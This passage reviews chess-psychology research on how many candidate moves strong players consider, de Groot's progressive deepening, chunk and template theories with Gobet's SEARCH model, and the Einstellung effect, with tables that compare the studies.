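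In position C, de Groot's five players considered an average of 5.6 moves each and ten different moves between them. Campitelli's four players averaged nearly ten each in the same position, and the grandmaster alone considered more moves than de Groot's players did together.

Time probably explains much of this. De Groot's players took about 19 minutes on average, but Euwe stopped after seven and visited only 25 positions. Campitelli's players all took more than 25 minutes, and his two masters used the full half hour and would have gone on. Campitelli advised caution with de Groot's numbers because he noticed in the printed protocols that de Groot had to remind two of the five to think as they would in a tournament. The tape recorder may also have caught moves that de Groot missed when taking notes by hand. The lower figure suits a strong player who stops when satisfied, and the higher one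 suits a player who uses all the time available.

Chassy and Gobet summarise this research as showing that strong players adapt their search to the task. They rely mostly on recognising patterns when the position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when the position is complex and they have plenty of time. This would explain why Saariluoma and Campitelli got such different results from players of similar strength. It also means that a figure from an easy position is a poor guide to a hard one, where players may consider more candidates or fewer.

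### More recent players

Players today have grown up with computers and large game databases, so figures from the 1940s or 1980s might be out of date. Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in Complex Decision Making*, repeated de Groot's procedure with two positions and 22 players. Eleven were grandmasters or International Masters, and the others were experts or Class A players. The stronger group searched faster than the weaker one, and both searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still found that their results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. The main result, on search speed, does not determine the number of candidates, because a player can use the extra speed to examine the same few moves more thoroughly.

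Przewoźnik and Biela made the most recent count of candidate moves. Their 16 Polish players had an average rating of 2229 and first practised thinking aloud until it no longer bothered them. They then analysed a sharp position in which White, to move, could take a rook but would soon be checkmated for it. The players thought for about 14 minutes and considered an average of 5.25 first moves, with a standard deviation of 1.5. This is very close to the averages for position A, so there is no sign that today's strong players consider many more or many fewer moves.

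The stronger Polish players thought longer and followed more lines, but they did not consider more first moves. Rating had a correlation of 0.60 with the number of fresh starts and −0.13 with the number of different first moves. With only 16 players, a moderate relation between rating and first moves remains possible in either direction. The eight women, whose ratings were about 190 points lower on average, considered significantly more first moves than the eight men. That would fit Gobet's finding that masters consider fewer moves than Class A players, but such small groups provide only weak evidence.

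Przewoźnik and Biela also had each player continue the game for two more moves, with the experimenter replying for Black. The number of candidates fell from 5.25 on the first move to 1.9 on the second and 2.1 on the third, and thinking time fell to less than three minutes per move. The players had presumably worked out much of what they needed before their first move.

This does not always happen. In De Groot's position B, the average rose from 3.3 candidates for the first move to 5.2 for the second. Still, a player in the middle of a game has usually done some analysis of a position before reaching it, so he may name fewer moves aloud than he has considered since the game began. A policy network computes its probabilities afresh for every position, so it is fairer to compare it with a player's first decision in an unfamiliar position, which most of these experiments measured.

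### How much the time limit matters

In Gobet's study, all four groups added new base moves at about the same rate, roughly one every two and a half minutes, and the groups with longer lists mostly thought for longer. But players do not produce candidates evenly, so multiplying this rate by the time available can give the wrong count. S21 thought for 13 minutes but had begun on five of his eight moves within four and a half minutes and on all eight soon after eight minutes. His total would have been the same if Gobet had stopped him at ten minutes, and a strict five-minute limit would have cut his time by about 60% but removed at most three of his moves.

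De Groot's grandmasters are the best available guide for a decision of about ten minutes, since they took 9.6 minutes and considered 4.2 moves on average. The Swiss masters took a little longer and considered 3.2. These players stopped when they were ready, but a player who runs out of time after ten minutes may leave some moves unexamined.

None of these studies counted the candidates players consider when they have only seconds to decide. Campitelli showed his four players 49 chess problems for five seconds each and gave them five more seconds to answer. The grandmaster named the right first move in 23 problems, the International Master in 18, the expert in four and the Class B player in two. Strong players can therefore find many good moves with almost no time to calculate. But the players gave only their chosen move. They may have thought of no other, or noticed several and had no time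 to mention them, so these results don't show that players consider only one candidate.

### Which figure to use

The type of position should come first in choosing a figure, because the same player can consider nine candidate moves in one position and only one in another. Thinking time and playing strength come next. The figures below count all the moves a player considers in a position, not the number considered at the same time. When the evidence comes from four or fewer players, the table gives the range of their individual totals, because an average would look more exact than it is.

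| Position | Player | Thinking time | Base moves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winning move (position A) | Mixed, from club player to grandmaster | About 15 minutes | 5 | 62 players, de Groot and Gobet |
| One winning move (position A) | Grandmaster | About 10 minutes | 4 | 5 players, de Groot |
| One winning move (position A) | Master | About 11 minutes | 3 | 12 players, Gobet; five considered more than three |
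| One winning move (position A) | Expert | About 15 minutes | 5 | 12 players, Gobet; de Groot's five averaged 3.4 |
| One winning move (position A) | Class A | About 18 minutes | 6 or 7 | 12 players, Gobet; five considered nine or more |
| One winning move (position A) | Class B | About 17 minutes | 5 | 12 players, Gobet |
| Sharp middlegame, first move | Around master strength | About 14 minutes | 5 | 16 players, Przewoźnik and Biela |
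| Sharp middlegame, next two moves | Around master strength | 2 to 3 minutes | 2 | The same 16 players; position B went the other way |
| No clearly best move (position C) | Mostly masters and grandmasters | About 19 minutes, free to stop | 5 or 6 | 5 players, de Groot |
| No clearly best move (position C) | Class B to grandmaster | 25 to 30 minutes | 8 to 13 | 4 players, Campitelli |
| One deep solution that the player knows to exist | International Master or grandmaster | 30 minutes | 1 to 4 | 2 players on two positions, Campitelli |
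| Any | Any | 10 seconds | No figure | Campitelli recorded only the answers |

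## Progressive deepening: how players return to a few moves and look further

The total count includes each move only once, no matter how many times a player returns to it. About half of the fresh starts by de Groot's players were on moves they had already examined. When they returned to a move, they usually looked further ahead or at replies they had skipped before. De Groot called this *progressive deepening*.

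### How often players go back

Across his 46 protocols, de Groot counted both immediate re-investigations and non-immediate ones, in which the player tried another move before returning.

| | Immediate | Non-immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols with at least one | 40 of 46 (87%) | 29 of 46 (63%) |
| Average per protocol | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Average in position A | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Average in position C | 4.2 | 3.8 |

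Only two protocols had neither. In 15 of them, the player took up the same move on at least three separate occasions.

De Groot thought that returning to a move after a detour depended more on how hard the choice was than on the player's habits. Position C, where no move stands out, produced the most returns of this kind, and all the players returned to an earlier move in position B. The weaker players did not repeat themselves the most in his protocols, so he rejected the idea that players do so because they forget what they have seen or can't make up their minds.

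### The four phases

De Groot divided most of the longer protocols into four phases. The player begins each new phase with the results of the previous one and demands more certainty.

During **orientation**, the player notices the main features of the position, looks for threats on both sides and forms a rough opinion of who is better off. By the end, he has some idea of how much he can hope to achieve, and usually a few moves or plans that seem worth trying.

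In the exploration phase, the player tries out candidate moves with sample lines a few moves long, generally starting with the reply that best tests the idea. If a line disappoints him, he sets the move aside, even though he hasn't refuted it. He can return to it later, as part of what de Groot called the *backlog*, a reserve of moves and plans.

In the investigation phase, the player seriously examines the more promising moves, including some he had left for later. He has a clearer idea of what a move has to achieve, and he calculates more lines and follows them further. A favourite usually begins to emerge.

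In the **proof** phase, the player checks his favourite move and tries to convince himself that it is right. De Groot divided this argument into a positive part, that the favourite achieves a certain result, and a negative part, that the other moves do not achieve more. The player may now look first at the opponent's weakest replies, to get them out of the way. The phase ends when he plays a move.

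The player often skips the negative part if the favourite move is good enough. In position A, which White can win by force, 18 of the 19 players chose the move they had examined last. In position B, three of the six players looked at another move after the one they eventually chose, found the alternative no better, and went back to their earlier choice without examining it again.

In his protocol for position C, Tartakower gradually narrowed his choice of moves. He started his analysis afresh 16 times, each time from one of the same four moves. He tried all four in the first eight starts, but only two in the last eight, pushing a pawn to d5 and moving a rook to e8. He switched back and forth between these two and finally pushed the pawn.

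The other boundaries, like the end of orientation, are partly de Groot's interpretation. He found that players rarely announced a new phase clearly, though one grandmaster said, after what he called a disorderly preliminary investigation, that he would now look at the possible exchanges in more detail. Short protocols often lack some phases, since a player who finds a satisfactory move at once has no reason to go through them all.

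### Cortlever's rook move

De Groot's main example is Cortlever's protocol on position B. Cortlever had Black, with a rook and two bishops against dangerous white pawns. He saw two plans, to block the pawns or to attack White's king. He thought for 15 minutes, then moved his rook to b8, a move he had examined in every phase.

| Phase | Base moves, in order | Longest line after the rook move, in plies |
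|---|---|---|
| Orientation | King to f8 and rook to b8, as illustrations of a plan | 3 |
| Exploration | King to f8, pawn to h5, **rook to b8**, king to f8, bishop to g5, **rook to b8** (twice) | 4 |
| Investigation | Bishop to g5, pawn to h5, rook to d8, **rook to b8** | 8 |
| Proof | **Rook to b8**, bishop to d2, pawn to a5 | 6 |

*The plies leave out turns that Cortlever skipped. De Groot did not count the two moves in the orientation phase as fresh starts.*

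Cortlever's opinion of the rook move changed several times. During orientation, he thought it would fail to keep White's rook out of his position. In the exploration phase, he first rejected it because White's rook could go to e7, and he nearly settled on the king move. Then he noticed that his own rook could capture a pawn in reply, so White would have to defend the pawn first. He returned to the rook move, tried different bishop and king moves after it, and still didn't like the result.

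At the start of the investigation phase, he looked for something better on the king's side. He tried the bishop move, the h-pawn advance and a different rook move, and dismissed each after a line or two. Then he combined two ideas, playing the rook to b8 before advancing the h-pawn. He called this line "Maybe not so crazy," and it was the first that pleased him.

In the last phase, Cortlever checked a different defence for White and a different order for his own moves, but followed the rook move no further than before. Progressive deepening can thus mean looking at more replies as well as looking further. He gave no clear verdict this time. He then tried a bishop move, which he found slow, and a pawn move, which he called nonsense, and decided that moves without the rook were too passive. De Groot thought Cortlever had privately concluded that he could play the rook move if he found nothing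 better.

The rook move also suited both plans, so Cortlever could choose it without deciding between them. He decided only after the experimenter had replied for White and asked him for a second move. He gave up the idea of blocking the pawns and considered moving the rook on to b5. He tested that move against several replies by White, liked the result each time, and played it.

### After a disappointing line

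The German psychologist Otto Selz had described a general order in which people try methods of solving a problem. When an attempt fails, they apply the same method to new material. Once the material runs out, they switch to another method, and when they have no methods left, they put the problem off until later. A chess player can postpone work on one move, but he eventually has to play something. He can also accept a less ambitious result than the one he was looking for, which a person looking for the one right answer can't do.

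De Groot adapted this scheme to chess. If a line turns out worse than the player hoped, he has the following options, roughly in this order:

1. Strengthen the line by looking for a better move of his own later in it.
2. Take another first move from the backlog that serves the same plan.
3. Find a new first move for the same plan, using what went wrong in the failed line.
4. Deliberately look around for other first moves.
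5. Re-investigate the first move that fell least short of his hopes.
6. Give up the plan and take another from the backlog, often with lower hopes.
7. Modify the old plan.
8. Look for a completely different plan.
9. Re-investigate the best of the plans he has already tried.
10. Reconsider how much he can expect from the position, then either analyse more deeply or review his results and choose.

The player generally changes as little as he can. He questions a later move before the first move, and the first move before the plan. This is also why he can return to a move he rejected. By the fifth step, he has run out of alternatives within the plan, and a move that seemed slightly disappointing earlier is now the best he has.

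No protocol contains all ten steps. A player who is still exploring may try a new move before one from the backlog, especially in a complicated position. The order applies only while he is looking for a good move. Once he is trying to prove that his favourite is best, he wants other moves to give bad results and has no reason to repair them.

De Groot derived the list by reading the protocols for typical sequences and remarks. He said he was building a framework for later theories, not testing a hypothesis, so the list is better evidence of the kinds of things players do than of a fixed order. A strict test would require predicting the next step in new protocols.

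### When a player drops a move

The simplest rule is that a player drops a move when its results are worse than the best he thinks he can get from the position. De Groot called this estimate the maximal expectancy. It changes as the player learns more, and it can make him drop a good move or keep a poor one.

A good result can raise a player's goal. If the first line he tries gives him a comfortable advantage, he may keep that move as a guaranteed minimum and look for one that gives even more. Repeated failures lower the goal. One master began position A by looking for a winning combination, decided there wasn't one, and then considered an ordinary attacking move.

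The player also has to decide how much evidence he needs to reject a move. He rejects it more readily if he has checked many replies, if the result is far worse than he hoped, or if he is confident in his judgment of the line's final position. For example, he rejects a move sooner if the line loses a piece than if it loses a slight positional advantage. Positions in the middle of an exchange are hard to judge, so players try to follow a line until the captures and threats are over.

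A player demands more evidence in each successive phase, and de Groot thought this caused progressive deepening. During exploration, a player will put a move aside after one poor sample line, but during investigation he wants to know whether he could have improved the line. Cortlever could therefore reject the rook move early and return to it later without contradicting himself.

Players also set moves aside to save work. M1, another Dutch master, looked at the winning bishop capture in position A and thought it promising, but it required a lot of calculation, so he considered moving the other bishop to h6. He explained afterwards that he would not have to work out all the variations of the capture if the other move proved even stronger. It didn't, and he went back to the capture. He returned to it three times after trying other moves. A player may also drop a move because it is risky, gaining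 a little if it works but losing the game if he has miscalculated.

Even in the proof phase, players rarely work out everything needed to prove a move correct. De Groot found that they often relied on a feeling or an impression for the rest. A player's last round of analysis therefore shows what convinced him, but it may fall well short of a proof.

### Returning at once or after a detour

One of the women's champions, W2, hardly ever went back to a move she had left. She thought about position A for 28 minutes and made ten fresh starts on nine different moves. The only move she returned to was the last of the nine, which she played. De Groot ranked that move second best of the 22 his players considered.

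In position C, she made 11 starts on eight moves in 20 minutes and never returned to one after leaving it. She played the rook to e8, which she had examined once in the middle of the session. De Groot saw her method as a weakness in how she organised her thinking, because she surveyed many moves without using the later ones to reassess the earlier ones. Her good choice in position A is a reason to be cautious about that judgement, at least for that position.

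De Groot reported that his weaker players generally seldom returned to a move after looking at others, though they took plenty of time and tried many moves. But he had few such players, and one of them, C2, did so three times in position A. Gobet counted returns in a larger sample and found a different pattern.

| Group | All re-investigations | Immediate | Non-immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
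| Experts | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Class A | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Class B | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

*Averages for Gobet's four groups on position A.*

Masters and Class A players went back to moves equally often, about six times each. Four out of five of the masters' returns were immediate, meaning they analysed the same move again before looking at another, while most of the Class A players' returns came after they had looked at a different move.

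The averages in the table varied too much within the groups for the differences between groups to be statistically significant, although the difference in immediate returns came close. The extremes give stronger evidence. The masters' longest run of episodes on a single move averaged 5.2, compared with 2.5 for Class A and 2.3 for Class B, and both gaps were significant. The largest number of separate times a player took up the same move averaged 1.4 for masters and 2.7 for Class A players, also a significant difference.

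Gobet had expected this result from pattern-recognition theory, since a master who sees the right move early can spend his time checking it. But the forced win in position A may explain much of the result, as well as the masters' short lists. Tartakower and Cortlever repeatedly switched between moves in harder positions, so frequent switching does not by itself indicate a weaker player.

### Progressive deepening as a search strategy

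Newell and Simon asked what kind of program would produce their college player's 25 episodes. A tree search can examine moves in several orders.

- A *depth-first* program follows one line to its end, goes back one step and tries the next alternative there. It finishes everything that follows from one move before it starts on another. It needs to remember only the line it is on.
- A *breadth-first* program looks at all the first moves, then at all the replies to them, and so on. It has to store every position until its turn comes.
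- A *progressive-deepening* program follows one line until it reaches a position calm enough to judge, and then returns all the way to the position on the board. There it chooses either a new base move or one it has examined before. It keeps a short summary of what it knows about each base move.

The player's behaviour fitted progressive deepening best. He almost always went back to the real position after exploring a line, often to repeat a base move he had already tried. Newell and Simon pointed out that this requires little memory. The player needs to keep only one imagined position in mind, and he can store it as a set of changes to the board in front of him. If he loses track, he loses only that line and can start again.

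At some points along a line, the player mentioned two or three moves instead of one. To account for this, Newell and Simon let their imagined program consider several moves, evaluate them without looking further ahead, and follow only one. They compared the resulting tree to a skinny Christmas tree, with a long trunk and short tufts of branches. Of the 15 places where the player mentioned more than one move, 11 had this shape.

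Fourteen of the 25 episodes dealt with the bishop capture on d5, the move he finally played. He began with it after little more than a minute and concluded that it would win a pawn, or perhaps a piece for a pawn. After five minutes, he looked for alternatives and rejected five in less than a minute and a half. He returned to the capture, found a better defence for Black and decided after nine minutes that it gained nothing. An attempt to set up a checkmate also failed. After 12 minutes, he returned to the capture again, went through Black's three ways of recapturing, and chose it four minutes later.

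Newell and Simon proposed several rules to explain this sequence. The player examines each base move largely independently of the others. He begins with normal replies, such as recapturing a piece, and turns to stranger ones on later visits. He keeps analyzing a move if it looks good and switches to another if it looks bad. He may break off to follow a new idea, and he looks for alternatives before choosing a move.

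The rule of staying with a winner and leaving a loser matched 16 of the 21 episodes it applied to. Other rules took priority in three of the remaining five, and the last two contradicted it. That is a good fit, but Newell and Simon wrote the rules for the same protocol they tested them on. They acknowledged that they could show only that such a program was sufficient to produce the behaviour, and that another might be too. Their rules also didn't explain how the player chose a new base move or decided when to stop.

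The two accounts differ slightly on what a player does after a disappointing line. De Groot's player first tries to repair the line, while Newell and Simon's leaves the base move after one bad episode. Part of the difference comes from how they divide the search into units, since a player can try a repair within a single episode. In both accounts, a player can return to a rejected move and starts from what they learned before.

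### How it differs from iterative deepening

Chess engines use a similarly named method, *iterative deepening*, in which a program searches to a small depth, then starts again and searches one ply deeper, and continues until its time runs out. The program uses the results of each search to decide which moves to examine first in the next. If every position had 35 legal moves and the program examined them all, the shallower searches together would add only about 3 percent to the work of the deepest one.

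According to a history by the computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Iterative Deepening* page, a researcher named Scott reported using repeated searches successfully in 1969. Jim Gillogly, who wrote the chess program Tech, later coined the term "iterative deepening" for a search that covers the full width of the tree to increasing depths. He wanted to distinguish it from progressive deepening, the increasingly focused search that de Groot had described.

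In position A, a full-width program would start every round with all 56 legal moves. It could skip later branches that can't change the result, but it would keep every first move. A human player begins with a handful and tends to concentrate on fewer as he goes on. He also searches some moves deeper than others. In one phase, Cortlever looked eight plies ahead after one rook move and dismissed another after two moves of his own.

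The program and the player also repeat their searches for different reasons. The program starts again because the depth it can reach in the available time isn't known in advance, and because a shallow search makes the next one more efficient. The player goes back to a move because his alternatives have failed, because he has noticed something new, or because he now wants stronger evidence. But both have a provisional answer if they have to stop early.

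### One line at a time

In all these protocols, the player analyses one line, reaches a result and then begins another. Young (2022), summarising the 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, reports that everyone Newell and Simon studied for it preferred to evaluate one sequence of moves at a time. Young attributes this to the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about.

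Thinking aloud could exaggerate the effect, because a person can name only one move at a time even if he is aware of several. The repetitions are better evidence. Newell and Simon found 74 points in their protocol at which the player had to supply the next move of a line, and at 21 of them he only repeated a move from an earlier episode. He went back to the board and rebuilt the line from its first move, which he would not have needed to do if he had kept several lines open at once.

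A player who analyses one line at a time can still have other moves in mind. To return to a base move and improve on the earlier analysis, the player has to remember something about how it turned out. Choosing a favourite also requires comparing it with what he remembers of the others. The protocols therefore suggest that the player calculates a single line while remembering brief verdicts on several other moves. Whether those other moves should be included in the number considered simultaneously remains open.

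## How candidate moves come to mind, and which ones the reports miss

A typical position has nearly 40 legal moves, and players who think aloud examine four or five. They don't explain what was wrong with the others because they never went through the full list. Psychologists generally accept that familiar patterns on the board bring a few moves to mind, but they disagree about how much of a strong player's skill this explains. Because recognition is so quick, players may also notice some moves and dismiss them at once without mentioning them.

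Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, estimate that masters can narrow the choice to three or four plausible moves, both in the current position and at every later point in a line. According to Gobet (2004), in *Role of pattern recognition and search in expert decision making*, an average middlegame position has about 1.8 billion continuations six plies long, but even grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations before they choose. Considering only four moves at every ply would cut the 1.8 billion to 4,096. To stay under 100, a player also has to ignore most of the plausible replies or stop many lines early.

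### Chunks and templates

William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed the chunking theory in 1973. A *chunk* is a group of pieces that a player has seen so often that they recognise it as a unit, as a reader recognises a word. To find players' chunks, Chase and Simon had them copy positions that stayed in view and rebuild others from memory. They concluded that two pieces probably belonged to the same chunk if a player placed them within two seconds of each other and the pieces were connected in the game, for example because one defended the other.

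Stronger players remembered much more of a position from a real game, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. Later studies found a small advantage with random positions. The theory predicts this too, since a player who knows more chunks is more likely to find a few of them on a random board.

In the theory, a chunk works like the first half of a rule: if this pattern is on the board, consider this move. In Position A, White's pawn on d4 is isolated, and Black's knight stands directly in front of it. Gobet and Simon give this placement as an example of where a piece belongs in such a pawn structure. A player who knows the pattern may think at once of exchanging that knight, and only two of White's 56 legal moves capture it. Other patterns will suggest a few more moves. The rest never come to mind, so the player hasn't rejected them.

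An early simulation suggested that a player needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks to reach master level. CHREST, a later program that learns chunks by scanning positions from masters' games, needs at least 300,000 to reach grandmaster level.

Gobet and Simon accepted two of Holding's objections to the original theory. First, according to the theory, storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds, yet players remember a briefly shown position well even after another task has interrupted them. Second, the theory's chunks, with at most six or seven pieces, seemed too small to suggest plans. They were small partly because players in the experiment could pick up only so many pieces in one hand. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer, the chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces.

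Their revised version, the template theory, keeps the chunks and adds larger patterns called templates. A template has a fixed core and several slots, which the player can quickly fill with details that vary from game to game, such as the square a bishop stands on. It gives the player access to promising moves, plans and an evaluation of the position, and it may lead to other templates. Gobet gives the example of a position that arises after 20 moves of the Panov attack, an opening line. Its template may connect to one for a type of endgame that often follows, so a player can think about the endgame without imagining all the moves in between. A coder would find no base move in such a jump, which is another reason a list of moves can leave out part of what a player considers.

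### The SEARCH model

Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, turned the template theory into a computer model of search, called SEARCH. The model doesn't play chess. It takes the number of chunks a player knows and uses probabilities to simulate, among other things, how far and how fast the player would search. In outline, an episode runs as follows:

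1. Generate a move from a chunk or template, or more slowly from general rules of thumb.
2. Make the move in the *mind's eye*, the player's mental picture of the board. This takes two seconds.
3. Repeat the process from the imagined position, while the picture steadily fades.
4. Stop when an evaluation is available, no further move comes to mind or the picture is too blurred to use.

The model evaluates positions in the same two ways. A familiar pattern can supply a verdict quickly, while rules of thumb take ten seconds.

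In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the model gets 62% of its moves from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from rules of thumb when it has 150,000 chunks, which Gobet treats as roughly grandmaster level. These percentages come from a simulation, not measurements of grandmasters, and the higher CHREST estimate shows how uncertain the number of chunks is.

The same knowledge can make search longer or shorter. It lengthens search by suggesting moves without effort, which leaves more time to look ahead. Templates also help a player fill in forgotten details of the imagined position. But a player who recognises that a position is winning has no reason to look further. At SEARCH's speeds, imagining a line of five plies takes ten seconds. Evaluating the final position by rules of thumb would take another ten, while recognising it would add very little.

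In position A, a player who can judge the final positions correctly needs to look no more than nine plies ahead to see that White is winning. The Class A player who calculated 23 plies may have gone on because he couldn't judge the positions along the way.

Gobet suggests that players learn which moves go with a pattern before they learn how to evaluate the pattern, because moves are more concrete. Players would then search more as they improve and less again near the top, which would explain why Saariluoma's strongest players searched less than his masters. The difference could also be due to chance, because Saariluoma's strongest group was small and SEARCH's results vary widely when it simulates only a few players.

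SEARCH predicts that average search depth keeps increasing with skill, but by less and less. The evidence is mixed. Charness followed a Canadian player for nine years as he rose from about 1600 to 2300 Elo, and found no significant increase in his search depth. But Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe experiments by van Opheusden and colleagues in which players of a simpler board game looked further ahead as they improved.

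Pattern-recognition theories in general predict that stronger players will mention fewer base moves and need less time for orientation. Gobet's masters did both, spending 1.1 minutes on orientation compared with 4.2 minutes for Class B players. But the theories don't predict that a master will have three or four candidates rather than two or six, so that number has to come from observation.

### How good the first move is

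If recognition supplies the candidates, the first one should usually be good. Klein, Wolf and colleagues tested this in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995) by having players generate moves and rating the quality of those moves. They concluded that skilled players tend to think of their strongest move first.

Johnson and Raab described a similar rule, "Take the First", in 2003, based on research with athletes. An expert generates options in order of how well they suit the situation, stops after a few and usually picks the first. In their study, experts stopped after three or four and chose the first more than 60% of the time.

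The 2022 experiment *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* tested the rule with 34 chess players, most of them competing in a university championship in Budapest. Each player saw four positions, two with a tactical solution and two with a long-term strategic one, without knowing which were which. For each position, players had 15 seconds to write down the best move, then 45 seconds to list candidate moves, meaning those they had considered before any detailed calculation. After four more minutes, they could keep or change their first choice. Two grandmasters rated the moves with the help of a chess engine, from 1 (a losing blunder) to 5 (the best move).

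| Group | Players | Average Elo rating | Candidate moves listed | Average quality of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 10 | 2506 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Experts | 14 | 2227 | 3.0 | 3.26 |
| Advanced players | 10 | 1659 | 2.8 | 2.60 |

The players listed 3.1 moves on average. It isn't clear whether this includes the move they had written down in the first 15 seconds. If it doesn't, the average could be as high as four. The masters listed the most moves, contrary to the hypothesis that they would list the fewest. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't overturn Gobet's finding about masters, but it is a reason not to assume that better players always list fewer moves.

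For the masters, the first candidate was significantly better than the second and third. The other groups showed no such order, perhaps because many of their lists had fewer than three moves. The 34 players also disagreed about the best move, with about eight different first choices in each position.

Thinking longer improved average move quality from 3.05 to 3.36, mostly in the tactical positions. The masters' moves were no better after four minutes than after 15 seconds. This could mean that very strong players can rely on their first thought, but there were only ten masters, and the difference between their improvement and the other players' fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

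Moxley and colleagues found in 2012 that thinking longer helped players at two skill levels. According to the 2022 paper, their stronger group had an average rating of 2194, close to that of the experts in the 2022 study. The two studies agree for players up to this strength, but it is still unclear whether the benefit disappears at higher levels.

Chabris and Hearst compared grandmasters' tournament games at about three minutes per move with games by the same players at less than 30 seconds per move. They counted a move as a blunder if it was at least a pawn and a half worse than a computer's choice. Blunders rose from 5.0 to 6.9 per thousand moves in the faster games, which Chabris and Hearst took as evidence that search is important. Gobet replied that an increase of about a third is small when players have less than a sixth of the time, so they must rely mostly on recognition. He also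 pointed out that this measure misses the small errors that decide many top games, so it may understate how much thinking time matters.

A player whose first candidate move is good may still consider others. Newell and Simon's club player began with the bishop capture in position A and eventually chose it, but he considered several other moves in between. Many players use later candidates to check the first, and sometimes they choose one of those instead.

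### Moves that go unspoken

Strong players notice the important parts of a position almost immediately. In an eye-tracking study that Gobet and Charness describe, players had to choose a move. In the first five places they looked, experts were more likely than intermediate players to look at squares that an International Master had marked as relevant. Each look lasted about a quarter of a second, so the difference appeared within little more than a second.

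In another experiment, players saw a small section of a board with two attacking pieces. Telling them which piece to attend to sped up the weaker players' responses but made no difference to the experts, who seemed to take in both attacks together. A strong player could therefore see a move and the reason against it before having time to report either.

Gobet's masters had plenty of time to try and drop several moves without mentioning them. They mentioned 58 positions in about nine episodes. At the speeds assumed in SEARCH, imagining those positions would take just under two minutes, and evaluating the last position of each episode by rules of thumb would take another minute and a half. The masters took more than 11 minutes, though they needed some of the remaining time to talk, study the board and come up with moves.

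The recording method seems to have had little effect on the number of different moves recorded. Gobet's tape-recorded players made 3.2 immediate re-investigations on average, compared with 2.4 for de Groot's players, whose words he wrote down by hand. Gobet thought the method might explain this difference. But the average number of different moves in position A was almost the same in both studies, so de Groot's notes may have missed some repetitions but few candidate moves. Neither method records unspoken thoughts, so this comparison can't show whether players considered moves they didn't mention.

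The written lists from 2022 are a better check because players wrote them within a minute and didn't have to put their reasoning into words. If strong players silently considered ten moves and reported only three or four, their lists should have been much longer than the spoken totals. But the masters listed 3.6 moves, while Gobet's masters had examined 3.2 aloud.

The positions were different, and the players had only 45 seconds to write. A player may also leave out a move he dismissed in a fraction of a second, or add one because he feels he ought to list more. Still, the lists contain no evidence of many other candidates that players could have reported if asked.

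### Looking for alternatives without finding them

Players can also make the opposite mistake of believing they are considering alternatives when their attention has hardly moved from the first idea. The underlying problem is the *Einstellung effect* (after a German word for a mental set), in which a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one.

Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 using puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles that needed the same long method, more than 80% of people kept using it on puzzles with a much simpler solution. On a puzzle that only the simpler method could solve, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of a group that hadn't practised the long method.

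*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes a similar effect that Saariluoma found in chess. He gave 12 players four problems solvable by a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The next problem allowed the same mate but also had two shorter solutions, and ten of the 12 missed both. After practising one of the shorter solutions, players found that one but still overlooked the other.

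Bilalić and his co-authors needed no practice problems for their own experiments, because strong players already know the smothered mate. They showed players a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three, and asked for the shortest solution. Every player quickly found the smothered mate and then said he was looking for a shorter one. If a player didn't find it, the researchers showed him the position again with one piece moved, so that only the three-move mate worked. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a review by the same team, gives the share of players who found the three-move mate in each version.

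| Players | Both mates possible | Only the shorter mate possible |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | 13% |
| Class C | – | 0% |

*The three weaker groups saw only the second version.*

International Masters did about as well with the familiar mate available as Class A players did without it. The distraction lowered their performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, or 600 Elo points. The strongest players were the least affected, but half of them still missed the better solution.

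The stronger players had already studied the position when they saw the second version, and this seems to have slowed them down. Those who had first seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds on average to solve the second version, compared with 37 seconds for a similar group who saw only that version.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters to find out what players were doing while they looked for a shorter mate. One group saw the position with both mates, and nobody found the shorter one. The other group saw the version with only the shorter mate, and everyone found it.

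The players in the first group said that after finding the smothered mate, they looked for something better. But their eyes kept returning to the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter one. The second group at first divided their attention equally between relevant and irrelevant squares, then concentrated on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the solution.

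Bilalić and colleagues conclude that a player's first idea directs his attention towards whatever fits it, without his noticing. This is strong evidence that a player can say he is looking for alternatives without considering any. It is weaker evidence about how many moves he has in mind, because eye movements show which part of the board has his attention but don't identify the moves he is considering. Experts take in several squares at a glance and often look at the empty squares between pieces, and a player can imagine a new move with the same pieces.

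Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found the same bias in attention when the familiar move was merely worse than the best one. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere. The first idea is therefore most likely to keep a player from considering others when it works reasonably well, because the player has little reason to give it up.

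### How far the count could be wrong

No experiment has measured how many moves players dismiss without mentioning them, so any correction for them is a judgement. The written lists suggest that the correction should be small, and counting the move that S21 named only during orientation would also add just one to his total. For the average player in position A, allowing for one or two silent rejections would raise the total from five to six or seven. Including every move that a player saw for an instant could raise it further, but it is doubtful that seeing a move so briefly counts as considering it.

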